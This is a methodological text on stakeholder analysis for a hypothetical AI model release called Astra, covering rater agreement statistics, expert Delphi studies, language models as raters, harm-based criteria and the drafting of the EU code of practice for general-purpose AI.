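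Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, says it is customary to require at least 0.8, and he accepts 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions. The alpha for these raters is below both. The limits are conventions, and choosing one means weighing the danger of using bad data against the loss of having no data.

However, the calculation above counts a 1 against a 3 as no worse than a 1 against a 2, so it ignores the fact that these raters never differ by more than one point. Another version of alpha accounts for the size of differences by using squared distances between scores. The average squared distance is 4 ÷ 15 = 0.267 between scores for the same actor and 126 ÷ 105 = 1.2 between any two scores in the table, so alpha is 1 − 0.267 ÷ 1.2 = 0.78. But the power scale only puts actors in order, and the version of alpha for such scales gives 0.72. This is the right figure to report,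 and it supports tentative conclusions. An analyst should pick the version before seeing the scores to avoid the temptation to report the highest figure.

Five actors are also too few for a stable alpha, because one of the fifteen scores can change the result. If rater C had given the independent evaluators a 1 instead of a 2, the first version of alpha would have risen from 0.61 to 0.80, and the group would have passed both limits instead of failing both.

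Alpha also has trouble with lopsided scores. Suppose all three raters gave all five actors a 1, except that rater C gave one of them a 2. Then 13 of the 15 pairs of scores agree, or 0.867. But chance agreement is also 0.867, because nearly every score is a 1, so alpha is exactly 0. Although the raters hardly disagreed, their scores contain no evidence that they can tell a powerful actor from a weak one. The remedy is to include some actors that ought to differ. Publishing percent agreement next to alpha lets readers spot the problem.

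### How experts did on the draft EU Constitution

DOSEI had at least two experts for each of 25 political actors, 75 experts in all. The actors were 23 national governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament. The questions covered 24 issues, and each question had two to five possible answers. The table shows some of the results.

| Actor | Experts | Percent agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
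| Germany | 4 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Sweden | 3 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Hungary | 2 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Hungary had the lowest alpha of the 25 and Germany the highest. Sweden would look fine if judged only by percent agreement, for which 0.8 is a common rule of thumb.

Dorussen and colleagues conclude that agreement was acceptable in most cases, which is generous by Krippendorff's limits. Only Germany and Luxembourg reached 0.8, and nine of the 25 actors reached 0.667. The European Parliament just missed the lower limit at 0.66, and the other fifteen fell further short. On a strict reading, the data on most actors should not support even tentative conclusions.

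A low alpha may reflect something about the actor, though. Experts agreed more about existing member states (0.64 on average) than about countries about to join (0.52). Dorussen and colleagues think agreement depends largely on whether an actor has a clear and well-publicised opinion. If the Hungarian government hadn't made up its mind, two honest experts could easily report different positions. The same would happen with the US Congress and Astra, where "divided" is a better entry than any number.

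The experts also named the issues that mattered most to their country. An issue counted as salient if at least one expert named it. In 20 of the 25 cases, agreement was higher on the salient issues than on all issues together, and in 14 it was substantially higher. Poland was an exception, although its government's view on how to share out votes had been widely discussed. The experts may have known what the government was saying but disagreed about whether it was sincere. A rater of the Astra actors could face the same problem with a company that calls for regulation.

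The interviewers also picked a "leading" expert for each actor, the person whose answers they trusted most. Thirteen actors had the three or more experts needed to check this choice. The leading expert agreed most with the others for six of them, fewer than one would expect. Leaving out the leading expert clearly lowered agreement in three cases (Denmark, Austria and Ireland).

In Sweden and Portugal, the other experts agreed with each other rather more than with the leading one. Dorussen and colleagues had done those interviews themselves and still trusted their choice of leading expert. They suggest that the others may have agreed on incorrect answers, but concede that the leading expert might have misreported the position for strategic reasons. The scores can't distinguish an expert who knows more than the others from one who is wrong without an outside fact to check the answers against.

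### When agreement is a sign of truth

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when to trust a majority. His jury theorem applies to people who each choose independently between a right and a wrong answer. If three people each have a 0.7 chance of being right, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784, compared with 0.7 for each person alone. With five people the probability is 0.837, and it approaches 1 as the group grows.

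If each person has only a 0.4 chance of being right, the same arithmetic makes larger groups less reliable. The majority is right with probability 0.352 in a group of three and 0.317 in a group of five, and in a large enough group it is almost certain to be wrong.

People also differ in ability. Dorussen and colleagues give an example of three people whose probabilities of being right are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The majority is right with probability 0.834, which is better than the average member (0.73) but worse than the best. If the best member is right with probability 0.9 and the other two are as good as each other, the majority does worse than the best member whenever the other two are below 0.75. So it can make sense to follow one outstanding expert, if that person can be identified. The European results suggest that identifying them is difficult.

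To see what this implies for agreement, take two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time:

- Both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- Both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
- They agree 68% of the time, and 94% of their agreements are correct.

Two experts who are each right only 20% of the time, because something systematically misleads them, also agree 68% of the time, but 94% of their agreements are wrong. The agreement rate is the same for both pairs, so nobody can use it to distinguish them. Agreement is evidence of truth only if there is a separate reason to believe the experts do better than a coin toss on this kind of question.

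Experts can agree on a wrong answer when official accounts are misleading. For example, three experts who knew only Shanghai's formal planning procedure would have agreed that property developers had no influence. For Astra, the raters would all depend heavily on OpenAI's own documents and a few press reports, so a mistake or omission in those sources could lead every rater to the same wrong score.

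Shared sources also break the theorem's assumption of independence. If three raters take their view of Washington's influence from one newspaper article, and such articles are right 70% of the time, their majority is also right 70% of the time, no more often than one rater alone. Asking raters to list the sources for each score helps reveal shared sources.

The question should also have few possible answers. Two experts who place an actor on a line from 0 to 100 will almost never choose the same point, even if both are well informed. It is better to ask which of the release options the actor preferred.

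The best available way to test the raters is to include a few questions whose answers will become public. Before a release, an analyst could ask whether a particular cloud company will sell the model, whether the government will ask for a delay, and whether a rival will copy the limits within a month. Raters who get most of these wrong deserve less trust on the questions that nobody can check. Three or four such questions prove little, but asking them over several releases builds a track record.

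### The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues ran one on AI risks, the largest recent attempt to get experts to rate the actors involved in AI. The earlier sections took a list of actor types from this study.

In the first round, in September 2025, the panel rated 24 kinds of risk, from unfair discrimination to dangerous capabilities, and could give written reasons. In October, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons, and could revise their answers. This was repeated in November. To save time, the forms in these later rounds came with each expert's earlier answers filled in. Of the 272 experts who qualified, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

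The team invited 826 people, directly or through other participants, and 163 took part. Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work, or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk. They came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Two were in Africa and three in Latin America. About 68% were men. Among the panellists, 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organisations, while only 12 worked for governments and 9 for frontier AI companies.

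Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For cyberattacks and weapons, 84 people claimed expertise. On average, they gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled attacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations carried on as they were, and 12% if organisations took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without further precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panellists are not trained forecasters, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

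The order of the risks deserves less attention than their size, because the five with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, practically a tie. The ranking also changed with the question. Over-reliance on AI came 20th by severity but 8th when all the panellists chose the three risks that worried them most.

For each risk, panellists rated each type of actor's vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. Vulnerability combined how much the actor had to do with AI and how badly the harm would hurt it. Users and affected members of the public got a median vulnerability rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose models and of specialised systems mostly got 3 or 4, since a disaster could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. Companies that supply data centres and data usually got 2.

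The order was almost reversed for responsibility. General-purpose developers got 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Affected members of the public got 2 or 3. Users got at most a 3 in the results, although the discussion describes their responsibility as moderate to high for many risks.

Few of the panellists worked for the two groups that the panel held most responsible. People in Ghana tended to see the most influence at their own level, and a similar tendency might raise or lower the responsibility that people assign to their own group. Only nine panellists came from frontier companies, too few to show whether developers agree with the panel about their own responsibility.

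The three rounds also make agreement harder to interpret, because the experts were no longer independent after round 1. Convergence can mean that they learned something or that they went along with the crowd. Experts who disagreed with the rest may also have been more likely to drop out. Anyone copying the method for Astra should calculate alpha from the first round and separately report how many raters changed their scores and why.

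### A consensus rule that favours extreme answers

Saeri and colleagues declared consensus on a rating when at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median. They found consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and diverge on middling cases.

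Part of that gap comes from the scale itself. Suppose the experts' private opinions form a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and each expert reports the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Anyone whose opinion lies above 5 still has to answer 5. The table shows the results for two panels whose opinions are equally spread out.

| Centre of opinion | Answers within one point of the median | Answers on the median | Consensus? |
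|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87% | 38% | No |
| 5 | 93% | 69% | Yes |

The panels disagree to exactly the same extent, but one passes because the scale ends at 5, so half of its disagreement doesn't show. This alone can't explain a gap as large as 81% to 14%, so experts probably do agree more about extreme cases, but the real difference is smaller than that gap.

The paper also states the rule in three ways. The methods section adds a requirement that more than 60% of the answers be on the median, the supplement requires more than 50%, and the chart notes mention only the 90%. The extra condition favours the ends of the scale even more. If the median is 5, more than half the panel must have answered 5, so the 50% version is met automatically, whereas in the middle of the scale a panel can have a median of 3 although few members chose 3. Publishing the full spread of answers avoids this problem,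 and the team has put its data online.

The responsibility score has a different problem because it merges obligation (who ought to lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). An actor can rate high on one and low on another. A company that runs data centres could switch off a dangerous model within minutes and contributes to every harm by supplying the electricity and chips, but it has no general duty to inspect what its customers run. A rater thinking about capability might give it a 5 and one thinking about obligation a 2, even though they agree on all the facts.

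One panellist argued that users should bear more responsibility than general-purpose developers, because a knife maker held responsible for stabbings would end up selling blunt knives. This argument is about obligation, so someone could accept it and still think that developers are the most capable of preventing harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they asked only about responsibility as a whole. They regard disagreement about it as largely a matter of values, whereas better evidence could in principle settle who is vulnerable.

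For the same reason, an analyst shouldn't use these responsibility ratings as power scores. Capability is close to power, but a body can have a duty to act without the means to do so. The team left one risk, the welfare of AI systems, out of its charts because the question was ambiguous. Some panellists took it to mean harm to the systems, and others took it to mean harm to people.

### Weighting, and disagreement on principle

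The choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice of raters. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated the readiness of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. A second rater independently scored seven of them, chosen at random. The ratings matched exactly on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two. One of those two was reading a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI partly relies on to monitor Astra.

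Ordinary kappa for these ratings, which cover seven items, is 0.53. Quadratic weights count a one-step disagreement on a four-point scale a ninth as much as a three-step one, and with them kappa is 0.74. By a common rule of thumb, 0.53 is "moderate" agreement and 0.74 is "substantial". Ansari chose the quadratic version in advance and published both figures, with a warning about the small sample.

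Sometimes no statistic or extra training will resolve a disagreement, because the raters want different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had a detailed scoring guide and practised together for 90 minutes, then each scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Overall alpha was 0.147, and the highest alpha for any quality was 0.209, for active listening.

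The worst agreement score was −0.203, for whether the answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this, including 96% of those a colleague gave a 4. According to the interviews, they disagreed because the strict rater wanted the AI to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested getting help.

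Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters held coherent but incompatible views of good care, and that an average of their scores matches nobody's judgement. They doubt that more training would help, since it might only produce conformity. The interviews support these conclusions, but the researchers may give up too soon on part of the problem. Whether an answer states that it comes from an AI is a question of fact, and three psychiatrists would rarely disagree about it. They could score that separately from whether it matters, on which they might still disagree. The study also can't show how consistent each rater was, because no rater scored the same answer twice.

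Stakeholder analysis mixes the same two kinds of judgement. Whether the Commission could restrict a model in September 2026 is a legal question, but raters' views on whether its claim to do so was legitimate depend partly on what they think of the EU regulating American companies. Training should not make them agree on that.

### Language models as raters

A language model can score all twelve actors, with reasons, in under a minute. It can help an analyst notice a missing actor or a score that contradicts the reason given for it. But it is a doubtful substitute for an expert, because its developer has already influenced how it ranks people.

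Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta rank the stakeholders in business decisions. Park ran each case repeatedly and turned the rankings into weights. For one of Meta's Llama models, Park compared versions from before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The training changed which stakeholders the model put first, and could reverse its original order. A company that uses such a model for decisions therefore takes on priorities that it didn't choose and may not notice.

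Aligned models were also much harder to sway with legitimate arguments about the situation. Park calculates how far a model's behaviour must shift to reverse its usual recommendation. If the model favours an option 90% of the time, the shift is 0.51 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. If it favours the option 99% of the time, the shift is 1.61, about three times as large, and prompts may not achieve that.

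A model's consistency is therefore easy to misread. If it gives the Commission a 2 in all ten runs, that shows only that one rater repeats its score. Counting the runs as ten experts would produce a high alpha that doesn't measure agreement between experts. Using models from different companies is better, but they learned from much of the same text and are likely to share some mistakes. When raters share mistakes, the jury theorem doesn't assure us that the majority is right. An OpenAI model would also be a questionable judge of how much influence OpenAI's critics should have.

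Park's experiments don't measure whether models agree with human experts, so anyone who wants to use a model should test that on the decision at hand. The analyst gives the model the same documents and definitions as the human raters, hides its scores from them, and calculates alpha for the humans alone and again with the model included. If alpha drops, the model is scoring differently from the humans. If it doesn't, the model might save some work on a later decision, though an expert should still score a sample.

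Models can also influence human raters indirectly. In the last round of the Delphi study, the panel saw a language model's summaries of the experts' comments on severity. The team reviewed the summaries, and the original comments were available below them. Still, busy experts may read only the summaries, in which case they all get the same model-written account of the debate.

### What to publish, and what to do when raters split

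Readers can judge a set of scores only if they know how the analyst got them. A short appendix is enough, with these entries:

- who the raters were, how the analyst found them, how many refused, and what ties they had to the actors
- the exact question, the scales, and the documents the raters received
- percent agreement and alpha for power, interest and position separately, with the version of alpha and the number of actors
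- the scores from before any discussion, and how many changed afterwards
- each rater's scores and reasons, without names if necessary

Raters may agree well on power and badly on position, and one overall alpha would hide that, so the analyst should calculate a separate alpha for each. With so few actors, recalculating alpha with one rater left out at a time is also worthwhile. If alpha rises sharply when one rater is left out, the analyst should talk to that rater before doing anything else.

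The next job is to find out why the raters split, and their written reasons usually show it.

| Cause of the split | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|
| One rater knew a fact that the others didn't | Send everyone the evidence and let them score that actor again |
| Raters read the scale differently | Rewrite the definition and have everyone score all the actors again |
| Raters hold different values | Keep the scores apart and say which view each one reflects |
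| The actor itself is divided or undecided | Record that, or split the actor into two rows |

In the invented example, raters A and C gave the Commission a 2 and rater B gave it a 1. Suppose that B only counted the number of sources of power the Commission has, while A and C made an exception for one strong source. In that case they disagree about the scale, so the definition should say whether one very strong source can earn a 2. The raters should then score all the actors again, because the clarification could change other actors' scores.

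It is better to run the analysis with each rater's scores and see what changes than to average them. Averaging is quicker, but it can turn a 1 and a 3 into a 2 that neither rater believes. With B's score, the Commission moves from the context setters to the crowd on the power-interest grid, and from dominant to discretionary among the salience classes. With C's score of 2, the independent evaluators move from subjects to players, and from dependent to definitive. If the conclusions stay the same under every rater's scores, the disagreement does little harm.

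Jafari and colleagues suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for more careful human review. For a model release, if raters were split over how badly an option could hurt bystanders, people would look for more evidence before deciding. If alpha is still below 0.667 after one attempt at repair, the analyst should report the range of scores instead of a single number, and either leave that actor out of any weighted forecast or run the forecast at both ends of the range.

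## Correcting for people the ranking leaves out

The usual methods rank actors by what they can do to the decision-maker. Before the launch, the hospital with the old software could do nothing to OpenAI. Several raters could all agree that it had no power over the Astra terms, and they would be right, so better scoring won't move it up the list.

Freeman defined stakeholders as those who can affect an organisation and those it affects. The power-interest grid directly measures people's power to affect the organisation, but captures how it affects them only through their interest. Mark Reed, who led the 2009 review of stakeholder methods, has since tried to fix this with a different team that includes Jensen. In *Analyzing who is relevant to engage in environmental decision-making processes*, they cite a 2021 review in which only 44% of stakeholder analyses considered marginalised groups,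 and argue that analysts have treated low interest and low influence as a reason to leave people out.

People often show little interest for ordinary reasons, such as not having heard of the decision, living far from those who make it, or finding the language off-putting. To allow for this, the public was given a 2 for interest in the Astra scores, but it still ranked low because it had a 1 for power.

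### Whether description is a defence

If an analyst uses a list sorted by power only to describe who influenced OpenAI, she can reasonably say that it doesn't have to be fair. But the list is a poor guide to whom the decision affected, which is also a factual question.

She can also reply that the method allows extra criteria, so anyone who cares about harm can add a column for it. How much that helps depends on how she combines the columns. If she adds power, interest and harm together, a powerful actor that the decision can't hurt can still outrank a weak one that it could ruin.

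### Harm as a fourth criterion

Jauhar and colleagues add a fourth attribute, harm, to power, legitimacy and urgency, and credit the idea to a 2022 article by Gloria Miller. Harm means how badly a project could affect an actor's interests. Miller's categories of harm include injury, surveillance, lost privacy, lost jobs and damage to the environment. Jauhar and colleagues treat any actor with two or more of the four attributes as important.

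One example is software that predicts whether people awaiting trial will commit crimes. The accused have hardly any power over a court's choice of software, but a wrong prediction could harm them and their claim is urgent, so the stakeholder list includes groups able to speak for them. In another example, the list for a diagnostic tool includes cancer patients as well as doctors and data scientists, because an inaccurate result could kill the patients.

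Adding harm as an attribute would raise the public from one attribute to two in the Astra table, which is enough to count as important. Hugging Face and the other harmed operators would go from two to three. But read literally, the definition of harm also covers the sales a rival loses to a better product and the income a criminal loses when Astra refuses to help him, so the analyst has to limit it to interests that the law or widely shared norms protect.

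The rule of two also leaves a gap. If a court's managers think the accused have no proper say in its software and see no hurry, the accused have only one attribute, harm, and are left out when they most need the correction. A simpler rule would be to include anyone who faces serious harm.

Jauhar and colleagues admit that these classifications are subjective, and think it hardly matters which attributes an actor gets as long as it ends up on the list. That is true for deciding whom to invite. They also warn that whoever runs the project usually decides who counts as a stakeholder, and suggest that a law could specify this instead.

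### Starting from rights

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, took a different route in a proposal to the Council of Europe, an international human rights organisation separate from the EU. A team building an AI system first identifies the stakeholders and the rights and freedoms that the system could affect. The answers help it decide how much consultation the project needs. The consultation itself has five steps:

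1. Analyse the stakeholders.
2. Reflect on the team's own position.
3. Set an objective for the engagement.
4. Choose a method.
5. Go back over the plans with what people said, and report.

The second step is unusual. A safety researcher in San Francisco may assume that everyone installs a software fix within a week because everyone she works with does. Thinking about how her life differs from a hospital manager's might make her check that assumption.

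An analyst can apply the same idea to a finished ranking by reading it from the bottom. For each option, she asks who, among the people it could badly hurt, would find it hardest to object, avoid the harm or recover. This takes a few minutes and needs no new scores.

The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted its own method, HUDERIA, as non-binding guidance in November 2024. It kept stakeholder engagement from the 2021 proposal as one of its four elements, alongside an analysis of the context, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. It has no element like the proposal's assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system meets its goals.

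Both versions suit a team that knows what its system is for. Astra is a general-purpose model, so a list of the rights it might affect would include nearly all of them. The approach becomes manageable once the analyst narrows the decision to one function, such as the advanced cyber tools.

### Interest, influence and impact

The 3i framework of Reed, Jensen and colleagues scores three things separately: interest, influence and impact. With a high or low value for each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of actor, and only those who are low on all three can be left out. Some of the types are easy to fill for Astra:

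- Affected but not interested: the hospital, whose manager has never heard of the model.
- Interested and affected: Hugging Face.
- Interested and influential: the US executive branch.
- All three: a large security firm that wants the cyber functions.
- Interested only: a student who reads everything about Astra.

In this framework, "interest" means what an actor says it cares about, but in the Astra scores it means what an actor stands to gain or lose, which is closer to what Reed and colleagues call "impact".

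The framework also distinguishes kinds of influence and impact. For influence, a landlord who can enforce a tenancy agreement has "power over" a farmer, while a farmers' union that persuades its members has "power with" them. For impact, the analyst considers both the long-term effects of the decision and the short-term effects of being consulted about it. People rarely ask about the effects of consultation, but these matter for security because a hospital that describes its old software at a public hearing also helps attackers find its weaknesses.

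The team refined the framework in workshops, turned it into a survey, and tried it on a project to restore wetlands and peatlands in a Scottish river catchment. They claim its wide adoption would be the most consequential change in stakeholder analysis since the grids of the 1980s. That overstates the importance of one extra column, although the column could often change who is invited.

One advantage of an impact criterion over a harm criterion is that it also covers benefits. An analyst who looks only for harm from a release will always find a reason to hold the model back, and will overlook the defenders who need it.

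### The twelve actors in two orders

The interest scores for Astra put a company's lost sales on the same scale as a hospital's lost computers. A separate impact score is needed, and it should have a stricter meaning. The scores below ask what the worst plausible harm would be under any of the three options, after the actor had done what it could to avoid or repair it:

- 0: nothing beyond inconvenience
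- 1: a loss the actor could absorb
- 2: a serious loss that it could mostly repair
- 3: lasting harm that it could neither avoid nor repair

When a row covers many people, the score is for those who would fare worst. The first ordering ranks the actors by power, with ties broken by interest. As before, the scores are illustrative judgements based on public statements.

| Actor | Order by power | Worst plausible harm | Impact | Order by impact |
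|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 8= | An attack shuts a hospital during an emergency | 3 | 1 |
| Operators of systems harmed in testing | 7 | Another break-in, months of repairs | 2 | 2= |
| Customers, including cyber defenders | 3= | A defender without the tools loses to an attacker | 2 | 2= |
| OpenAI's leadership and board | 1 | A second scandal, with lawsuits | 2 | 2= |
| US executive branch | 2 | Attacks on agencies' own computers | 1 | 5= |
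| OpenAI's safety and research staff | 3= | Blame, lost jobs | 1 | 5= |
| Investors and cloud distributors | 3= | Lost money | 1 | 5= |
| Rival developers | 8= | Lost customers, similar limits | 1 | 5= |
| Independent evaluators and researchers | 8= | Research that the model refuses to help with | 1 | 5= |
| European Commission | 6 | More work | 0 | 10= |
| UK AI Security Institute | 8= | More work | 0 | 10= |
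| US Congress | 12 | Criticism | 0 | 10= |

The public rises from joint eighth to first, and Hugging Face's group from seventh to joint second. The Commission falls from sixth to joint tenth. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.33, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The public bodies score low because their job is to protect other people, whose losses already count in the public's row.

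The public's place in the ranking depends on scoring it by the people who would fare worst. Most people would probably lose nothing, so an average would put the public near the bottom. A critic could object that almost any decision might ruin someone in a group of millions. One safeguard is to count only kinds of harm that have happened before, which includes cyberattacks that disrupt hospitals. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through computers that lacked a Windows update, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

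The scores also measure how bad an attack would be but not how likely it is. The argument about Astra was mostly about how much the model would raise that likelihood.

Adding the three scores together would hide most of these differences. The US executive branch, the customers, the harmed operators and the public would all get 6, and OpenAI's leadership would be first with 8. Two separate rankings are more useful, because a campaigner can use one to decide whom to lobby and the other to decide on whose behalf.

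To make the correction, the analyst returns to the list of actors. The earlier rule divided an organisation only if each part had its own means of affecting the decision. Under that rule, the hospital would stay grouped with the rest of the public, because it has no such means. For people who bear the consequences, a large difference in harm is enough to justify a separate row. Here, the thirteenth row would be small organisations that run old software and provide essential services.

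### Remedies after the harm

A decision-maker might accept all this and still prefer to release a model now and put things right later. Hopkins and colleagues, who analysed AI supply chains by power and urgency without legitimacy, looked at how well that works. They distinguish four remedies:

- recourse, which stops the harm
- repair, which returns the victim to the earlier state
- reparation, which compensates
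- prevention

A remedy happens only if it is possible and if the necessary parties agree to it or have to accept it.

They apply this to an invented case. A hospital uses one company's software to transcribe doctors' dictation, and another company's model to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An update makes the dictation software worse at recognizing some medical terms when spoken by doctors with certain accents. The sepsis model then gets bad data, and doctors respond more slowly to some patients in danger. Hopkins and colleagues compare the hospital's chances in three kinds of market.

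| Market | Recourse | Repair | Reparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few firms each own a whole chain | Hard: the hospital can't drop one feature, and leaving is expensive | The firm can trace the fault, but fixes what suits its business | The hospital sees little of the system, though comparison with rival firms helps |
| One firm owns all the AI models | The hospital must drop the whole bundle | The patient-records platform may spot the bad update, but the firm needs pressure from regulators or many customers | Possible in court, but the hospital has little bargaining power |
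| Many small firms | Easy: change supplier, though the new one may rely on the same dictation software | Perhaps impossible, because nobody can trace the fault | Refunds are likely; a lawsuit needs proof of who caused the fault |

Prevention looks the same in all three, since the hospital can always rely less on the sepsis model. The table is based on careful reasoning about a hypothetical case, not on interviews or fieldwork. It also puts patients in the same row as the hospital that treats them, which is the weakness this section addresses. Unlike the hospital, a patient with sepsis can't change the supplier and may not learn that software played a part.

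A bystander to Astra is worse off than the invented hospital, because the bystander has no contract with anyone. OpenAI could close an attacker's account, but it could not restore the hospital's files. To win compensation, the hospital would have to show that the attacker used Astra, which might be difficult if the attacker used three models. Prevention would protect such people far better than any remedy after an attack, but the decision-maker chooses the preventive measures before launch, when these people have no say.

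### Who gets tools and who gets asked

Developers have many tools to help them with responsible AI. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) began with 1,313 papers and ended with 226 tools, such as checklists, questionnaires and software for finding bias. They sorted the tools by role and stage of development. Two team members first labelled a small sample separately, with agreement (alpha) of 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for roles, and then divided up the rest.

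Only 82 of the tools (36.3%) came with any evidence that they worked or that people could use them, and even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Of those 82, about 64 (78.0%) addressed developers, about 9 (11.0%) addressed end users and about 8 (9.8%) addressed affected communities, with some tools in more than one group.

The timing of tools for affected communities and end users is a bigger problem than their number. At the first stage, when an organisation asks whether an AI system is worth building, Kuehnert and colleagues found one validated tool for affected communities and none for end users. Many of the tools for these two groups are for monitoring, after any harm has begun. One lets people check whether a developer trained a model on their writing, but only after the training has happened.

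Power doesn't fully explain the pattern. Leaders of organisations have the most power over these systems, but they appeared in only 18.3% of the validated tools. Researchers seem to make tools for people like themselves, who collect data and train models. The review also excluded anything written for governments, so it shows a gap inside companies and may miss ways the public reaches regulators.

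Researchers can ask ordinary people directly. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) gave 40 American participants short stories about harm from AI-generated news and asked who should do what to prevent it. They merged similar answers, which left 228 proposals. Another 86 people then rated samples of the proposals by how much they agreed with them and how high a priority they should be.

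Government was responsible for the action in 27% of the proposals, more than any other actor, but in only 10% of the five highest priorities for each type of harm, behind news publishers, technology companies and schools. Bans and strict limits, many of which governments would have to impose, got low ratings. Some good ideas came from just one person each. For example, one person proposed that companies should need users' consent to train personalised AI on their data, and the proposal scored 6.24 out of 7 for agreement.

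Counting how often interviewees mention an actor may not show how important that actor is, because frequency and importance did not match in this study. Barnett and colleagues stress that their samples were small and unrepresentative, and some proposals had as few as five ratings per story. The design would still suit Astra, because participants could read about an attack on a small hospital, propose who should have done what, and rate one another's ideas without knowing how the model works.

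### Scoring developers on participation

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) scores AI producers on participation with the AI Pluralism Index, the equally weighted average of participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Only public evidence counts. A company gets no credit for a feedback form, but it does for a consultation if it publishes what it decided about the proposals and why.

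Among the first producers scored, with a cut-off of September 2025, OpenAI came first with 0.32 out of 1 and Anthropic second with 0.20. These scores average only the items for which the team found evidence, which was about 40% of the items for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. If the missing items are spread evenly over the four parts, the range of possible scores is easy to work out:

lowest score = coverage × score on known items

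highest score = lowest score + (1 − coverage)

OpenAI's range is 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's is 0.06 to 0.78. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so the index can't yet show which company gives affected people more of a say. Mushkani recommends using the lowest score when buying AI systems, which is sensible because it rewards companies for publishing. He acknowledges that it also rewards companies that don't practice what they publish.

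### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a good test because its organisers set out to include many people. The code is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act, which the Commission enforces. In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft it. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), nearly 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia took part in four working groups.

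Participants could speak at meetings or send written comments within two weeks. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) also announced separate workshops for developers with the experts who chaired the drafting, on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to developers. In January 2025, for example, the Commission scheduled five working-group meetings on the second draft, followed by workshops for developers and for member states.

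The number of participants alone made the open meetings a weak way for people to give input. If 1,000 people were split evenly into four groups and each group met for two hours, each person could speak for about 29 seconds.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and lobbying documents. They concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules, Euronews (2025) reported in April. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* adds that other participants could often respond only with emojis on an online platform. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also wrote to the Commission to object. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati complained that a few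 leading American companies were again getting privileged access as the process neared its end.

The European Commission, which organised the drafting, however, describes it as inclusive and transparent, and lists civil society, copyright holders, academics and companies that build on other firms' models among those involved. The final text was due in early May and came out on 10 July. Between those dates, Euronews (2025) saw an internal document about a workshop to persuade companies to sign. The Commission and a board of member states later confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

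Neither side disputes that developers had more access, but they disagree about what it achieved. The critics campaign against corporate lobbying, so they were likely to find it, but their evidence includes the companies' own papers. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since Meta refused to sign the code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that industry participation shaped the code to a significant extent. It also notes that general-purpose AI entered the AI Act late in the negotiations, which left the legal duties rather vague. Vague duties give more influence to whoever writes the details.

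An analyst could separate access from influence by noting, for each change between the second draft and the final text, who asked for it, who opposed it, and whether the drafters gave a reason. A change that only developers wanted, with no reason given, would be fairly strong evidence of their influence. The evidence would be weak if academics wanted the change too, because the drafters may have agreed with the academics.

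Developers also had power over the drafters that no hospital or copyright holder had, because the code is voluntary and would be useless if no company signed it. The Commission's reason for holding extra workshops for developers was that the code was addressed to them. That is a fair reason, but people with something to lose from a badly run model had a different reason to be heard, and the timetable had no special workshop for them.

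### What wider participation costs

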